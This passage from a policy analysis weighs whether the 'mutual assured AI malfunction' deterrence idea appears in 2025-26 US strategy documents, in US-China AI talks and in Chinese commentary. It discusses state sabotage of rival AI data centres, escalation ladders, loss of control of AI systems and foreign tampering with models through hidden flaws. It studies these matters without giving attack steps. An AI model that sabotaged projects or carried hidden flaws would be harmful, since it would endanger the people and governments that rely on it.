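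The rule's mention of companies probably refers to Anthropic, but the rule is also relevant to Delaney's suggestion that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so. That threat would be weaker if agencies could show that no one had tampered with their models.

The memorandum directs the intelligence agencies to prioritise "collection and analysis" of foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. This broadens the AI Action Plan's instruction on foreign frontier projects. Such intelligence would be useful for MAIM, and the instruction could even cover a careless foreign laboratory that was about to lose control of its system. But the memorandum's response to these threats is diplomatic. It directs the secretary of state to prepare a strategy for sharing the findings with allies and working with them, and does not order any disruption.

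The memorandum conflicts with MAIM more directly than the AI Action Plan did. The plan's strictest security standard covered only government data centres, but the White House now wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to help private developers protect their most advanced AI. This help could include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and improving the "physical and cyber security of our Nation's data centers". Under MAIM, those companies' data centres are the ones that most need to stay vulnerable to sabotage.

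The conflict has limits. Only willing companies will take part, and they might remain open to a determined attack by China even with the government's help. Some of the protection is against theft, which is also a concern in the paper. The memorandum mentions distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. However, locks and guards around a data centre protect it from sabotage as well as theft.

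The memorandum's aim is harder to reconcile with MAIM. Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is the closest that any of the seven documents comes to the kind of statement the paper warned against, although Trump was writing mainly about getting existing AI to military and intelligence personnel and did not announce a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

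The memorandum uses the word "malfunction" in a definition of how agencies should respond when their own AI systems break down or come under attack, not in reference to mutual assured AI malfunction. It does not contain the words "MAIM", "sabotage", "deter" or "superintelligence".

### What the seven documents contain

| Document | Date | On foreign AI projects | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
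| Genesis Mission order | 24 November 2025 | Nothing | Silence, despite the Manhattan Project comparison |
| National Security Strategy | Dated November 2025, released in December | Monitor technological advances abroad | Weak unnamed parallel on intelligence; contrary policy on vulnerability |
| Pentagon AI strategy | 9 January 2026 | Nothing specific | Contrary policy in its aim of dominance |
| National Defense Strategy | 23 January 2026 | Nothing | Silence |
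| National cyber strategy | 6 March 2026 | A threat to cyber adversaries in general | General cyber deterrence, not a match; mild contrary policy on data centres |
| Order on frontier models | 2 June 2026 | Nothing | Silence on deterrence; weak unnamed parallel on reporting |
| National security memorandum | 5 June 2026 | Collect and analyse intelligence, and share it with allies | Weak unnamed parallel on intelligence; contrary policy on security and aims |

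The parallels concern intelligence and reporting, which a government would want for many reasons. In the June memorandum, the administration moved in the opposite direction from the paper on vulnerability, which is a more distinctive part of the paper.

Hegseth's AI strategy has a classified annex, and the June memorandum called for one within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Either annex could contain options for disabling a foreign AI project, or something as routine as a list of intelligence targets. But secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a public threat than it would have been under earlier administrations, because this one was already publicizing its offensive cyber operations.

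## China, US-China talks and other governments

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge" for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to be stable. A classified American plan to disable a Chinese AI project, for example, would not deter China until Beijing learned of it. Most policy proposals need to persuade only one government, but MAIM has to be understood in both Washington and Beijing. Congress can pass a bill on chip exports whether or not anyone in Beijing has read the case for it.

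In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hendrycks and colleagues may have meant the phrase more loosely, but the strict meaning shows why private conviction is not enough. Suppose Chinese leaders have decided to sabotage any American bid for superintelligence, and American officials suspect this. If the Chinese leaders do not realise that the Americans suspect it, they may think their threat has gone unnoticed and carry out a small attack to draw attention to it. American officials may then mistake this for the start of a large attack.

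A cruder kind of deterrence could work even if nobody in Beijing had heard of MAIM, because an American president might hold back simply out of fear of Chinese sabotage. The paper's prediction could therefore come true without any Chinese engagement with the idea, but the stable arrangement proposed in the paper probably requires it.

### What Chinese specialists have written

In March 2025 Hendrycks said that, as far as he knew, China was not yet discussing the idea. There has been little evidence either way since then. One Chinese-language web search combining a translation of the term (相互确保人工智能失灵) with the paper's title and the names of Schmidt and Hendrycks returned only English pages. This single search doesn't show that Chinese scholars ignored the paper, because "malfunction" has other possible translations, such as 故障 and 失效, and foreign search engines cover Chinese journals and social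 media poorly.

Chinese specialists wrote about AI risk between China and the United States in 2026. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Hendrycks and Khoja also assume mutual distrust but want the threat of sabotage to back any restraint, while Xiao thinks cooperation on safety can begin without that threat.

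Her centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy, has also published a warning that governments could easily mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation. This is a problem for MAIM, because if a software fault ruins a training run, its owners will find it harder to believe it was an accident when a rival has made known that it is ready to sabotage such runs. A denial would not help much, since the lower steps of the paper's escalation ladder include covert sabotage. Knowing the steps in advance is much less useful to a government for recognising an accident than for judging a real attack.

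The same Tsinghua document mentions the danger that AI could help small groups or even individuals misuse biology. This danger is also central to the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but biologists and AI researchers were worrying about it well before 2025. The Tsinghua document concludes that China and the United States should keep talking about AI safety while they compete.

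Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai who wrote around the time of the May 2026 summit were mainly interested in whether talks would last. Fudan's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) discussed whether the meeting could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. After the visit, Fudan's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) stressed sustained dialogue and shared bottom lines, which are limits that both governments accept. Under MAIM, by contrast, each government enforces a limit on the other without needing its agreement.

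Xiao Junyong (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, worried about AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making and thought that time for cooperation was running short. His commentary appeared in Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, so it is better evidence of what Beijing is willing to publish in English than of what its officials think in private.

None of these four articles mentions MAIM in its title or opening lines, though any of them could discuss it later. The writers at Tsinghua and Fudan are academics who do not speak for the government, so even an essay on MAIM from one of them would show only that the idea had reached Chinese experts. The common knowledge the paper describes would also require American officials to know that the idea had reached people who could order an attack.

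Other Chinese commentary may help explain the lack of interest in MAIM. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In July, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. The commentators expected more American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. According to MAIM, the country that is falling behind has the strongest motive for sabotage. People who believe that China is catching up or already winning therefore have less reason to think about Chinese attacks on American data centres. They would have more reason to worry about American attacks on Chinese data centres, but these commentators expected economic pressure.

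China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, four months after the MAIM paper, so its drafters could have known about the idea. A search of the full Chinese text would show whether the plan treats superintelligence as a threat between states or mentions interference with AI projects. The answer would have limited value, though, because a government is unlikely to threaten sabotage in a plan addressed to the whole world.

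### From Geneva to the White House

Before the talks of 2026, American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao Qian found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

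Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

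The White House seems to have used "strategic stability" to mean a steady relationship in general. It put the phrase at the head of a list of economic deals and added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which is the language of trade. The phrase has a different meaning in nuclear theory, where it describes a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. That is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM to achieve for AI.

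On 20 September, shortly before Xi arrived in the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that economic officials there discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

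In Geneva, a National Security Council official and a State Department envoy led the American side. In 2026 the treasury secretary became the main US official speaking publicly about AI talks with China. A finance ministry can negotiate about chips and tariffs, but it does not command cyber forces, and a threat to disable data centres would be more credible coming from officials who do. Such officials may have had their own conversations in private.

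Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he called for AI to stay "under human control", and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them with China.

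Xi's remark is relevant to the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. But he was asking for safeguards, and nothing in the remark suggests that China would act against a country that refused them.

### Two versions of the September agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published accounts of the outcome, which are nearly identical. The countries would set up a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", hold another round in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

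The Chinese version refers to "AI", while the American one uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole technology. The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not superintelligence in the paper's sense. Searching American documents from late 2026 for "superintelligence" will produce many false matches, some of them in texts about ordinary chatbots.

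According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government did not use it in its English text a day later. The difference is harmless in a press release, but MAIM depends on both countries understanding a threshold in the same way, and they have not yet agreed on a name for the technology.

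Neither version of the AI agreement includes threats, inspections or limits on what either country may build. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. This promise may be more useful for MAIM, because generals would have to explain that an act of sabotage was limited and not the first step of a war.

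### Alerts about accidents

Bessent described the planned channel, which would let each government alert the other to serious incidents, in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

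The plan for incident warnings is the closest the talks came to the paper's proposal for clear signals, but the warnings would have a different purpose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. An American official would use the channel to tell Beijing that an American system had gone wrong. Under MAIM, the official would tell Beijing that a Chinese project had gone too far and what would happen if it continued. The same channel could carry both messages, but the plan Bessent described includes only the first.

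The two uses could also conflict. A government that expected sabotage would hesitate to use an alert channel to report that it was losing control of a model, because the report would warn its rival and give it an excuse for sabotage.

As of mid-November, public statements had not established who would staff the channel, what would follow an alert, or what would count as a serious incident. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness in deterrence, but in this case the duty to report incidents is also vague.

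The exchange of testing methods also only partly matches the paper's ideas on transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues want something comparable to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory to look for military preparations. Two countries could exchange testing methods without letting each other inspect any AI projects. Bessent was also talking about tests before a model's release, but the most dangerous project under MAIM might never release anything, because a company could use its best model only to design the next one.

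| What MAIM needs | Nearest result of the 2026 talks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage | A channel for AI incidents | Governments report their own accidents and make no threats |
| Known thresholds and escalation steps | Plans for alerts about serious incidents | No public definition of "serious" or of the response |
| Inspection of rival projects | An exchange of testing methods | Neither side gets access to the other's projects |
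| Limits on bids for sole control | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both countries go on competing |

These parallels with MAIM are weak and don't mention it by name, and older models explain them better. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren took as their model an existing agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something from them. Someone who had never heard of MAIM could easily have designed the September agreement from these precedents.

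### Human control in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) describes the new agreement as covering major decisions and notes that neither government has explained how it will work.

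The agreement would do little to restrain a race to superintelligence because it concerns how armed forces use AI. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile and still automate all of its AI research. The agreement would apply to MAIM only by requiring a person to approve any AI-run cyberattack on a rival's data centre. That could make the lower steps of the escalation ladder slightly safer if both countries complied.

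BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without defining it. Given how he uses the word, he may just have meant AI. The article also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which would be a notable change from Trump's position in September, but a short summary on a financial news site is weak evidence without an official text to confirm it.

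Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought both sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade. Ng also quotes Trump telling Xi that while they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". That promise depends on both men staying in office, which makes it even weaker than the American pledges that Delaney doubted would outlast superintelligence. Supporters of MAIM would say that this weakness is why they prefer a threat.

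The three summits moved the governments towards talking about accidents, and the public accounts of what they agreed on AI contain no threat against either country's projects. This is some evidence that MAIM is not official doctrine between them, though Bessent and He were very unlikely to announce a threat of sabotage alongside a trade truce.

### Other governments

How Britain, the European Union and India have received MAIM is an open question that only a search of their parliamentary records and strategies could answer. Their response matters less to the theory than China's, because they are less likely to seek sole control of superintelligence or to be the first to attack another country's attempt. Russia may matter more than they do, because it could try to sabotage an American project even if it were far from building superintelligence itself.
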